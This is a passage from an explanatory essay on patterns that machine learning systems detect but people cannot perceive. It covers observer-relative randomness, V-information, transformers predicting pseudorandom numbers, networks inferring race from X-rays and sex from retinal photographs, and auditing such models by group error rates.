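# Patterns that machines can use and people cannot perceive, and how people can judge such work

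## How data can look random to one observer and ordered to another

Programs that learn from examples can pick up regularities that people do not notice in the same data. For example, a trained program can infer a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. Programs that search through very large numbers of candidate answers can also arrive at game moves, device layouts and proof steps that specialists see no reason for. In both cases, the work is hard for people to judge because they cannot see or cannot follow its basis.

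Most of the ideas that help here are older than the programs. Researchers in information theory and cryptography have worked for decades on messages that are gibberish to one reader and readable to another, and psychologists have spent about as long measuring how much a person can take in, remember and report.

### Three gaps between a person and a machine

A *perception gap* exists when a system can distinguish inputs that a person, given the same data, cannot tell apart. Suppose a café is playing one of two orchestras' recordings of the same symphony. A song-recognition app identifies the right recording after a few seconds, but most customers hear the same sound and could not say which of the two it is.

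A *comprehension gap* occurs when a person can see an output but cannot understand why it is right or how it works. For example, someone watching a skilled player solve a Rubik's cube can see and record every twist without knowing why a given twist helps.

A *checking gap* means that a person has no reliable way to tell whether an output is right, whether or not they understand it. For example, when a garage says it has changed a car's brake fluid, the owner understands the claim but cannot tell from the driver's seat whether it is true.

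These difficulties often occur together but can also occur separately. The person watching the cube has no checking gap, because they can see whether each of the six faces is a single color. This is an *outcome test*, which checks the result itself and requires no understanding of the method. Other examples are comparing a result with a known label or measurement, or seeing whether a game was won. The car owner, by contrast, has full understanding but no outcome test.

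Perception gaps turn up mostly with *classifiers*, trained programs that assign each input to one of several categories. A classifier is essentially a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a small classifier to decide whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer that has spread. They used up to 32,000 patches from one Dutch hospital, each with a label taken from pathologists' annotations. These labels were the *ground truth*, the correct answers established independently of the system. The parameters started at random values. For each batch of patches, the program output probabilities, and an optimisation procedure adjusted every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the probabilities were from the labels. Training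 stopped after twenty passes through the data. On slides held back from the same hospital, a random cancerous patch got a higher score than a random cancer-free one about 98% of the time. On slides from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its tissue differently, the figure was about 94%. Nobody told the program what a metastasis looks like, so it could use anything in the pixels that lowered the loss. Pizzochero and Ratti think it learned some features of how the first hospital prepares slides along with signs of the disease. Researchers call a feature a *shortcut* when it predicts the label in the available data but is not what the user meant the system to rely on.

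### Randomness as a failure to predict

Cryptographers found it more useful to ask whether an observer with a given amount of computing power can detect a pattern in data than to ask whether the data itself contains one.

One way to test a sequence for randomness is to have an observer predict each symbol from the ones before it. If the observer does no better than chance, the sequence is random *for that observer*. The formal version of this test applies to generators that stretch a short secret seed into a long string of bits. A generator passes if no procedure that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one whose running time does not grow too fast as the string gets longer) can guess the next bit with more than a negligible advantage over a coin toss. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) credits this version to a 1982 result of Andrew Yao. If no such procedure can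 predict the next bit, then none can tell the string from real coin tosses, and the reverse is also true.

Under *observer-relative randomness*, data is random for an observer who cannot predict it better than chance with the computation available. The same data may stop being random for that observer if they get more computing power or a better method.

The classical measures of information assume unlimited computation, so they don't reflect what a particular observer can work out. Claude Shannon's entropy is the average number of bits it takes to record an outcome, given the probabilities of all the outcomes. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. By Kolmogorov's measure, a million digits from a random-number routine are hardly random, because a short program prints them, but this doesn't help an observer who doesn't have the program and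 can't find it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built the observer into the formula. Let Y be what the observer wants to predict, X what the observer gets to see, and V the set of prediction rules this observer is able to use. Each rule f takes a value of X, or nothing at all (written ∅), and returns probabilities for Y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is then

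H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f\[x\](y) that any rule f in V can reach.

The term −log₂ f\[x\](y) is a measure of surprise in bits: zero if the rule gave the true answer probability 1, one bit if it gave it probability ½, and so on. *Predictive V-information* is the drop in surprise that seeing X brings:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

In words, this is the number of bits that X saves an observer who can use only the rules in V. If V contains every possible rule, the quantity equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, it can fall to zero even when X completely determines Y. Xu and colleagues require that the observer can always ignore X, so access to X never makes predictions worse on average. It can still make an individual prediction worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of the measure for individual instances, which is negative when a predictor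 would have done better without X.

By Shannon's measure, an encrypted message carries exactly as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation can turn one into the other. But a human reader learns almost nothing from the encrypted version and a good deal from the plain one, so decryption creates usable information for that reader. This cannot happen with Shannon information, because no processing of X can increase its mutual information with Y. One can object that decryption only uncovers what was already there. That argument is mostly about the word "create", and I_V does not settle it, but I_V does measure how much the reader gained. Xu and colleagues extend the point to images. Processing cannot increase the Shannon information that raw pixels carry about a label, but a network that turns pixels into good features makes the label much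 easier to predict.

Finzi and colleagues split data into the part an observer can learn and the part that stays noise. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimizes the program's length plus the surprise left over. The length of that program is the *epiplexity* of the data, meaning the structure an observer with budget T can extract. The leftover surprise is the *time-bounded entropy*. They prove that when a secure generator stretches k secret bits to n output bits, the output has a Shannon entropy of k, but for any polynomial-time observer its time-bounded entropy is close to n and its epiplexity is close to a constant. With a 128-bit seed and a million bits of output, the Shannon entropy is 128 bits, while the time-bounded entropy is about a million bits and there is almost nothing to learn. The result assumes that secure generators exist, which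 cryptographers conjecture but nobody has proved.

Other researchers took up the idea quickly. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies it to language models that train on their own output, where useful data must be neither too simple nor too hard for the learner at its current stage. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies both frameworks to the question of how physicists should verify findings made by machines. None of this work describes V for a human being, which is needed for judging people. An engineer can say which functions a given neural network can express, but no such list exists for a radiologist, so a person's V has to be estimated from what that person can predict.

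### Twelve numbers and the rule behind them

Here are twelve whole numbers between 0 and 63:

24, 3, 50, 21, 28, 55, 22, 41, 32, 43, 58, 61

The numbers rise and fall. No number repeats, and neither does any difference between consecutive numbers. Most people would have to guess the thirteenth, with a 1 in 64 chance of being right.

The numbers come from a *linear congruential generator*, a simple recipe for making random-looking numbers:

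x(n+1) = (a·x(n) + c) mod m.

"Mod m" means the remainder after dividing by m. Here a = 13, c = 11 and m = 64, so each number is the remainder when 13 times the previous number, plus 11, is divided by 64.

| x(n) | 13·x(n) + 11 | remainder after dividing by 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 323 | 3 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 661 | 21 |
| 21 | 284 | 28 |
| 28 | 375 | 55 |
| 55 | 726 | 22 |
| 22 | 297 | 41 |
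| 41 | 544 | 32 |
| 32 | 427 | 43 |
| 43 | 570 | 58 |
| 58 | 765 | 61 |
| 61 | 804 | 36 |

The rule reproduces every term, and the thirteenth is 36.

Someone who knows that the numbers come from this family, and that m is 64, can work out a and c from three consecutive terms, here 24, 3 and 50. Subtracting one step of the recipe from the next cancels c and leaves 50 − 3 = a·(3 − 24), or 47 = −21a, up to multiples of 64. Since −21 and 43 differ by 64, this is the same as 47 = 43a. Multiplying both sides by 3 gives 141 = 129a. When divided by 64, 141 leaves remainder 13 and 129 leaves remainder 1, so a = 13. Then c = 3 − 13 × 24 = −309, which leaves remainder 11, so c = 11.

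An observer can also see only part of the order. The twelve numbers alternate between even and odd, and their remainders on division by 4 repeat the cycle 0, 3, 2, 1. Such generators have this weakness whenever m is a power of two and the sequence visits all m values before repeating. The k-th binary digit from the right then cycles with period 2^k. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) gives the short proof, along with the conditions on a and c, which 13 and 11 satisfy.

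V-information measures, in bits, how much the current number, X, helps each of these observers predict the next number, Y. Without X, all 64 values of Y are equally likely, so Y carries 6 bits of uncertainty. An observer who cannot use X gains 0 bits from seeing it. One who has noticed that even and odd numbers alternate can rule out half the values and gains 1 bit. One who has noticed the cycle of remainders gains 2 bits, and one who knows the rule gains all 6. Shannon's mutual information between X and Y is 6 bits in every case.

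The weak digits are also easy to hide. Replace each number by 1 if it is 32 or more and by 0 if it is less, so that only the top binary digit survives, and the sequence becomes

0 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 1

The even–odd trick is gone. So is the three-term algebra, which needs the full numbers.

### What a trained network can predict

Working programs use stronger generators than this one. A *permuted congruential generator* follows the same recipe but keeps the resulting number hidden. It outputs only a scrambled extract of that number, made by shifting, rotating and cutting its bits and comparing one part with another bit by bit. NumPy, a standard library for scientific computing, uses this type of generator by default. Tao and Barkeshli wanted to know whether transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, could learn to predict such output.

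In the basic set-up, the hidden number has 16 binary digits (so m is 65,536) and each output has 8, so a blind guess is right one time in 256. The training data combined 1,024 values of a with 1,024 values of c, with one sequence of 513 outputs for each pair, or about 540 million outputs in total. The test used values of a and c that had not occurred in training, so the network could not rely on remembered sequences and had to work out each new generator from the outputs it was given.

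Networks trained on a single generator type predicted a new sequence with close to 100% accuracy after seeing 128 of its outputs. A network trained on a mixture of types, which also had to identify the type, got above 90% after 512 outputs. Tao and Barkeshli compare this with a published attack that requires the attacker to know the generator's parameters a and m in advance.

The most striking result came from plain congruential generators, not the permuted kind, with their output cut short and m again at 65,536. When the sequences showed only the top digit of each number, like the string of zeros and ones above, the network predicted the 256th digit correctly 95% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

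Accuracy also rises in steps, at positions that are powers of two. In plain congruential generators, the short cycles of the low digits complete at these positions. The same steps appear for permuted generators, so some trace of those cycles seems to remain after the scrambling, though Tao and Barkeshli have not identified it.

The network needs more context as m grows. Reaching 90% accuracy takes about ½√m outputs, a relation Tao and Barkeshli measured for m from 2^14 to 2^22. From m = 2^20 upward, training from scratch stalled. After 75,000 steps, accuracy at the 640th output was 4%, above the 0.1% expected from guessing but too low to be useful for prediction. Accuracy at the same position rose to 97% when they started from a network that had already learned a smaller m and mixed in 1% of easier sequences at the beginning. NumPy's default generator has a 128-bit hidden number. If the square-root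 relation held that far beyond the measured range, which is very uncertain, a network would need 2^63 outputs, or about nine billion billion. Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographically secure generators to future work.

I_V depends on experience as well as computing power, and the network was trained on half a billion outputs from the same family with the same m. That puts it closer to a person who knows the recipe and lacks only a and c than to a stranger looking at twelve numbers. The study compared the network with classical attacks and brute-force search, not with people.

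### How much a person can take in

People, unlike the network, start with a wrong idea of what randomness looks like. Behavioral Scientist's *Why Randomness Doesn't Feel Random*, an excerpt from a 2023 book by the mathematician Kit Yates, shows three pictures of 132 dots each. One plots ants' nests, one plots seabirds' nests, and one shows dots that a computer placed at random. The random dots clump, while the nests are evenly spaced because the animals keep their distance from each other. Many readers pick one of the evenly spaced pictures as the random one. Listeners made the same mistake with Apple's iPod when they complained that "shuffle" played the same artist twice in a row. Apple then made the feature less random so that it would feel more random.

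The excerpt gives no error rates, but the odds for the string above are easy to calculate. It ends in five ones, which looks like a streak with a cause. A fair coin tossed twelve times produces a run of five or more about 27% of the time. People miss order that is there, as with the twelve numbers, and see order that isn't, so whether someone sees a pattern is weak evidence of whether one exists.

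*Human information processing in complex networks* (2019) measured people's reaction times to sequences of stimuli to gauge their surprise. Each extra bit of information in a transition slowed them by 32 milliseconds. But even when every transition carried the same amount of information, reaction times differed consistently depending on how the transitions were linked, so the information people perceived was somewhat different from the information in the sequence.

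I would not attribute this gap to the limits of human memory, even though the network needed 128 outputs of context and people are usually said to hold seven items in memory, plus or minus two. That figure is George Miller's from 1956, and *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) recounts it along with the later finding that experts pack more into each item.

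Still, people probably lack a way to use the network's 128 outputs, rather than the memory to hold them. The outputs come to 1,024 binary digits. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites a contestant who recalled 1,467 binary digits after studying for five minutes. A champion could therefore memorize the outputs, and anyone else could write them down.

Zheng and Meister estimate that almost every kind of human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, counting only the differences that matter to the task. A fast typist makes 10 keystrokes a second, and each carries only about 1 bit because English is so predictable. The typist slows down drastically when copying random letters. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so a record-holder who inspected one for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded took in 65 bits at about 11.8 bits per second. The estimates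 range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only an order-of-magnitude figure. The 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can pass on about 1.6 billion bits per second, so roughly one bit in a hundred million reaches behaviour.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski dispute how widely the figure applies. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises their published comment as saying that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they believe carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals used to stand or walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he called the argument for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026)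 adds that the existing estimates all come from people acting through a natural body and a fixed interface. The low figure still applies to judging a diagnosis or a proof, because such work is highly deliberate.

The limit of 10 bits per second explains only some of what people miss. At that rate, a person would need almost 14 years without sleep to take in the network's 540 million training outputs, so nobody will learn the trick that way. But the verdict on a medical image is often yes or no, a single bit, which a radiologist can easily report. If the verdict is wrong, the radiologist's perception filtered out bits that mattered, or the radiologist couldn't compute the right answer from the bits that remained.

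### What an evaluator can certify

The *evaluator*, the person or system that decides whether a machine's output is good, is also an observer with limits. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026), a single-author preprint, states as a lemma that judgement is bounded by perception.

Let P(s) be what an observer perceives when shown an input s. Grouping inputs that produce the same percept divides all possible inputs into cells. The observer computes any verdict from the percept, so the verdict has the form f(s) = g(P(s)). If P(s) = P(s′), then f(s) = f(s′), so the observer must reach the same verdict on inputs it cannot tell apart. For example, a colour-blind person who cannot tell a red ball from a green one must give the same verdict on both when shown them one at a time, though with the right procedure that person can still test someone else's claim to see a difference.

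A test can show that an examinee makes the distinctions the evaluator can make, but not whether it makes finer ones. For example, an evaluator who can only tell even numbers from odd ones might send an examinee numbers from a set of 64 and accept any reply of the same parity. An examinee that cannot tell 24 from 3 has to answer both in the same way, so it fails on one of them. An examinee that can tell even from odd can pass, and so can one that can tell all 64 numbers apart, because any number of the right parity is accepted. If the examinee passes every time, the evaluator can conclude that it tells even from odd, but not whether it can tell one even number from another.

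Mahran's proof assumes that the evaluator tries every distinction it can draw, and that each reply depends only on how the examinee perceives the current input. The lemma is close to a definition written in symbols, so the fact that it comes from a recent preprint matters less than it would for an experimental claim.

A more serious limit is that Mahran's model records only which inputs an agent separates. Mahran explicitly sets aside whether the agent can compute the right answer from them, which is what V-information measures. A person can tell the twelve numbers above from twelve random draws, because the digits differ, but cannot say which sequence came from a rule. So in practice a perception gap can have two quite different causes. Either the difference never reaches the observer, and only a sharper instrument will help, or it arrives in full and the observer has no rule for using it.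 The second kind of gap can close very fast, since someone given a card with "times 13, plus 11, remainder after 64" written on it can verify all twelve numbers in a few minutes with a pencil.

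## Medical images that reveal a patient's race or sex to a machine

The best-studied perception gaps in medicine concern facts about the patient, not diseases. A trained network can identify a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, and their sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Doctors don't learn to do either, and the available evidence suggests they perform at about chance. The network's answers are easy to check against the patient's record. Problems arise when a network trained to find disease picks up the same information, because nobody asked for it and nobody can see it in the image.

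### Scoring a classifier on pairs of patients

Studies of these networks mostly report the *AUC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph, but there is a simpler way to read the number. Pick one random patient who has the trait and one who doesn't, and compare the scores that the network gives them. The AUC is the probability that the patient with the trait gets the higher score, with ties counting half:

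AUC = P(score with trait > score without trait) + ½ · P(the two scores are equal).

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 98% for lymph-node patches in the previous section was an AUC of 0.98.

Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three patients with the trait, and 0.7 and 0.3 to two patients without it. Matching each patient who has the trait with each who doesn't gives six pairs. The patient with the trait scores higher in four of them, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. But a rule such as "call everyone above 0.5 positive" would go from flagging three patients to flagging none. A good AUC therefore doesn't rule out a badly placed threshold, which matters for audits.

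### Race in X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) used nine collections of images in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. The three largest each contain chest X-rays of 53,000 to 91,000 patients. Two of these, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, are public, and the third belongs to Emory University. The other six cover chest CT, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck. The team used patients' self-reported race as the ground truth and treats race as a social category, not a biological one. The chest X-ray work covered Asian, Black and White patients, and the rest covered only Black and White patients.

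The abstract reports an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms, and describes this performance as holding up under *external validation*, meaning on data from a source not used in training. The detailed results are less uniform. On chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 at the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.91 to 0.98 at other hospitals, depending on the hospital and the racial group. For chest CT, it fell from 0.96 to 0.87 on one outside collection and 0.90 on another, and the second had only 23 Black patients. The mammograms all came from Emory, so the 0.81 was not externally validated.

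There is less evidence about how well people do this task. Gichoya and colleagues describe a "widely held, but tacit, belief" among radiologists that it is almost impossible, but their paper reports no experiment with human readers. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop on Medical Image De-identification* states that radiologists perform no better than chance. It seems unlikely that radiologists have an unrecognized ability to do the task, but the comparison between them and machines should not be treated as a measured result.

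### Explanations that failed

The network may have inferred race from something ordinary, such as body weight. If so, body weight alone should predict race about as well as the image does. Gichoya and colleagues tested several such features in this way.

| Candidate explanation | AUC for race from this factor alone | AUC for race from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index (CheXpert) | 0.55 | 0.98 |
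| Disease labels (MIMIC-CXR) | at most 0.61 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Disease labels (CheXpert) | at most 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Breast density (mammograms) | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms) | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together (Emory X-rays) | 0.64–0.65 | 0.97–0.99 |

The researchers also held some factors constant. The image networks still reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with a similar body-mass index, and 0.91 to 0.95 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease. The researchers also tested whether bone density could explain the results, because earlier studies had found average differences between Black and White patients. Bone is the brightest part of an X-ray, so they clipped the brightest pixels, and the AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95 or 0.96. They could not confirm that the clipping had removed every trace of bone.

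A network trained on a version of MIMIC-CXR with the same mix of diseases in each group reached only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. The figure appears in a table in the paper without discussion. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding much of it, so the drop may come from having fewer training images, but it could also mean that disease contributes more than the other tests suggest.

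These tests rule out simple stand-ins, but they don't rule out body build or disease altogether. An X-ray shows how fat, muscle and bone are distributed, which a single number like body-mass index doesn't capture. Gichoya and colleagues accept that many small features together could be partly responsible, but they found no specific feature that explained the result.

### Filtering until the X-ray disappears

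The team then tried to locate the signal in the image. One method was to remove either the coarse or the fine detail.

A digital X-ray is a grid of brightness values. A standard calculation, the Fourier transform, rewrites the grid as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. Wide stripes, or low frequencies, make up the large shapes, such as dark lungs against paler surroundings. Narrow stripes, or high frequencies, make up edges and fine texture. Filtering then works as follows:

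1. Transform the image into a map of wave strengths, with the widest stripes at the centre.
2. Draw a circle of a chosen diameter around the centre.
3. For a *low-pass filter*, set everything outside the circle to zero. For a *high-pass filter*, set everything inside it to zero.
4. Transform the map back into a picture.

A simpler version of this filtering uses averages instead of waves. Suppose a row of eight pixels has brightness 10, 12, 10, 12, 20, 22, 20, 22. Averaging neighbours in pairs gives the low-pass version, 11, 11, 11, 11, 21, 21, 21, 21. Subtracting that from the original gives the high-pass version, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1. A viewer would mainly notice the jump in brightness halfway along the original row, which is missing from the high-pass version.

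With low-pass filtering, performance dropped sharply only when the circle had shrunk to a diameter of about 10, which leaves a severe blur. With high-pass filtering, performance stayed high up to a diameter of 100, by which point no anatomy was recognisable and, to the radiologists on the team, "it was not clear that the image was an x-ray at all". The networks had trained on filtered images, so they could learn whatever was left in them. The result shows what information survives filtering, but doesn't mean that a network trained on normal X-rays would work on filtered ones.

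The signal was also present in almost every part of the image. Gichoya and colleagues divided the X-rays into a 3 × 3 grid and found that removing any one square made little difference. In most cases, a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. Shrinking the images to 160 × 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even 4 × 4 pixel images did better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

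These experiments don't settle whether the signal is too faint for people to see or would be visible to someone who knew what to look for. The filtering shows only that a network can identify a patient's race from an image that people can't recognise.

### Later attempts to find the cause

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, asked whether the signal lies in the shades of grey rather than the anatomy. They counted how many pixels had each level of brightness and ignored where the pixels were. According to Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, these counts alone were enough to identify race. Such a signal could easily survive in one ninth of an image. The finding does not explain why the shades differ between groups.

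Machines may be able to predict race partly because of how staff take the X-ray. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, studied technical settings such as the view position. A standing patient usually faces the detector, with the beam entering from behind, while a patient too ill to stand often has the X-ray taken from the front, in bed. The two views look different, so if one racial group has more X-rays of one type, the view helps to predict race. Lotter also found that correcting for such factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, a harm that the section on audits below describes.

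This undermines one of the arguments in the 2022 paper. Gichoya and colleagues reasoned that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert went through the same locations and procedures, "presumably independently of race". They also found that networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital site could still predict race. But staff can take images in different ways with the same machine in the same room, so neither point rules out an effect of how the images were taken.

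*RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors, but the evidence for "largely" is weak. The team trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays, kept White and Asian patients whose race it predicted with more than 95% confidence, and used an automatic tool to describe in words how the two sets differed. This does not establish that the network relied on those differences, and selecting only the most confident predictions makes any difference look bigger than it is in ordinary patients.

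Researchers have come closer to locating the signal in heart MRI scans. *An investigation into the causes of race bias in artificial intelligence–based cine cardiac magnetic resonance segmentation* reports that a network could predict race from a single scan with very high accuracy. The network responded most strongly to fat under the skin and to image artefacts. Its accuracy stayed high after the team removed the heart from the images and fell when they cropped tightly around the heart. This is better evidence than a description because the researchers changed the image and measured the effect. It also shows why the body-mass index test was not conclusive, since an image of fat contains much more detail than a ratio of weight to height.

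Sutariya and Petersen also changed the images, but they studied diagnostic networks. They trained a network to recognise diseases using only the frontal views in MIMIC-CXR. They then froze it, so that its internal features could no longer change, and trained one new output layer to predict race from those features. They did this with unaltered images and with images prepared in three different ways.

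| Preparation of the image | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Diagnosis AUC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Area outside the lungs masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Local contrast adjusted | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 |

The race figures are not directly comparable with the much higher 0.97, because they measure something different. The 2022 study trained the whole network to find race, while this one predicted race from features the network had learned for diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it reduced the race signal at the second hospital with little loss in diagnostic performance. But cropping made no difference at the first hospital, and the race AUC stayed above chance even after masking. They call racial shortcuts "diffuse", meaning spread over the whole image,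 and their results fit that description.

Differences in how the images are acquired and in tissue outside the organ of interest therefore explain part of the models' ability, perhaps a large part, but not yet all of it. A full explanation would have to account for hand X-rays and mammograms as well as chest X-rays. If the explanation is complete, holding the suspected causes constant should lower the AUC to near 0.5.

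### Information that is present but unused

A diagnostic network may contain information about race without using it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues explain how in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), using networks whose final layer weights a set of learned features. Two tasks can use exactly the same features, weighted differently, and still be unrelated.

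Suppose a network has two independent features, x₁ and x₂, with equal variance. Its disease score is x₁ + x₂, and race corresponds to x₁ − x₂. Anyone with access to both features can recover race perfectly. But the covariance of the sum and the difference is Var(x₁) − Var(x₂), which is zero, so the disease score is uncorrelated with race. Predicting race from frozen features, as in the table above, therefore cannot distinguish this harmless case from one in which the diagnosis depends on race.

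Sutariya and Petersen report that, as a control, Glocker's team ran the same test on a network trained only on everyday photographs and could predict race from its features about as well as from the diagnostic network's. Because the control network had no diagnostic reason to learn about race, the test gives little sign that diagnostic training had added a racial shortcut.

Other evidence suggests that diagnostic models use demographic information. Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues compared many such models in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. According to Everyday AI, the models that best predicted demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic performance between groups. This is a correlation across models, and the researchers say only that the models may be using demographic shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes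 earlier work by the same team on brain scans, which compared the regions that mattered for detecting Alzheimer's disease with those that mattered for predicting sex or race. The team concluded from the overlap that the disease classifiers used demographic cues.

### What a radiologist cannot notice

Suppose a hospital's software reports that a chest X-ray is normal, and a radiologist checks the same image. The radiologist can look for a missed tumour or fluid around the lung, but can't tell from the image whether the software's verdict depended on the patient's race. The radiologist would judge two X-rays the same way if they differed only in the racial signal. Knowing the patient's race from the record doesn't show whether the software used it either.

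*Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* also concludes that people cannot recognise a discriminatory system just by looking at its images. This affects many products. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024) counts 882 AI-enabled medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration as of May 2024, of which 671 were for radiology. Human review is a reasonable safeguard against visible mistakes in any of these devices, but not against discrimination that reviewers cannot see in the images.

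Gichoya and colleagues think it could be impossible to remove the signal from the images, because so much of the image has to be removed before the signal disappears. As a partial measure, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, altered images during training and testing to disguise demographic information. They report that this reduced the detection of race and made the results fairer. People still have to count the errors to know whether such a measure has worked for patients.

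### Auditing by group error rates

An auditor can compare a network's error rates across groups without seeing the signal or understanding the network. This requires a set of images with known diagnoses, the network's result for each image, and each patient's group. The auditor calculates two rates for each group. The *false-positive rate* is the share of patients without a disease whom the network flags as having it, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of patients with the disease whom it misses. This is an outcome test applied to groups, because a single patient's result can't show a difference in rates.

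Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, focused on *underdiagnosis*, in which the network wrongly declares a patient healthy. This error is especially harmful because the patient may get no treatment. According to Gichoya and colleagues' summary of the findings, using such networks would cause more Black and female patients than White and male patients to be wrongly declared healthy.

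Comparing AUCs between groups can miss a difference in error rates. Suppose healthy patients in group A score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and sick ones score 0.6 and 0.7. In group B every score is 0.15 higher, so the healthy patients score 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, and the sick ones score 0.75 and 0.85. Both groups have a perfect AUC of 1. But if a hospital flags everyone above 0.5, it flags none of the healthy patients in group A and one of the four in group B.

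*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) covers 299 chest X-ray models, tested on data from two hospitals. None had a statistically significant race difference in AUC at either hospital, but the false-positive rate differed significantly by race in 259 of the models on MIMIC-CXR and in 140 on CheXpert. Changing the data used to pretrain the networks' feature-extracting part did little to reduce the difference. Among models pretrained on unaltered data, 146 of 156 had a significant difference, with a median of about 9 percentage points. Among those pretrained on race-balanced data, 75 of 78 did, with a median closer to 10. Removing demographic terms from the text reports used in pretraining also had little effect, as 25 of 26 models still showed the difference.

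A gap in error rates does not prove that the network used race. In CheXpert, Black patients are on average 5 to 8 years younger than Asian and White patients, and 33% of their scans show fluid around the lung, compared with 41% or 42% for the other two groups. Such differences can shift error rates by themselves. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test data so that the groups had similar ages and disease rates, which removed only part of the gap. An audit should report both the unadjusted rates, which describe what happens to the hospital's actual patients, and the adjusted rates, which help explain why.

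Audits also need many patients. Suppose the true false-positive rates are 20% in one group and 29% in another. With 100 healthy patients in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the audit could easily miss the 9-point gap. With 1,000 in each group, the margin is about 4 points. Small groups make this difficult. MIMIC-CXR has fewer than 2,000 Asian patients, and many will not have the disease label being audited. Patients of unknown race make up 15% of MIMIC-CXR and 28% of CheXpert, and an audit by race has to leave them out. For this reason, Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical image collections record self-reported race where possible, along with routine audits by race, sex and age.

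### Sex in photographs of the retina

A *fundus photograph* shows the back of the eye, including the retina, its blood vessels, the bright optic disc where the nerve leaves, and the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp vision. Eye doctors have examined this view since the mid-1800s without learning to tell men's eyes from women's. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues trained a network on about 1.78 million images to predict heart-disease risk factors, and it could also predict sex with an AUC of 0.97.

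Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) came close to this in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, with a tool that requires no programming. They used 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study of volunteers. Their model had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% on later photographs from the same study. Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

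Most of this fall in accuracy seems to come from diseased eyes, though such a fall can also mean that a network relied on quirks of one camera or one population. In the 144 Moorfields photographs with a healthy fovea, accuracy was 85.4%, almost the same as on the original data despite the different camera. In the 108 with a damaged fovea, it was 69.4%. The fovea may therefore contain part of the signal, though disease there could also accompany changes elsewhere in the eye.

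The network could often identify a person's sex even from poor-quality photographs. Korot and colleagues tested it on 714 UK Biobank photographs that they had set aside because specialists could not see the main structures well enough to grade them, and it was right for 77% of them.

### Teaching doctors what the network found

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) wanted to turn this kind of ability into something a doctor could learn. They worked in four phases and used separate sets of photographs to form ideas and to test them.

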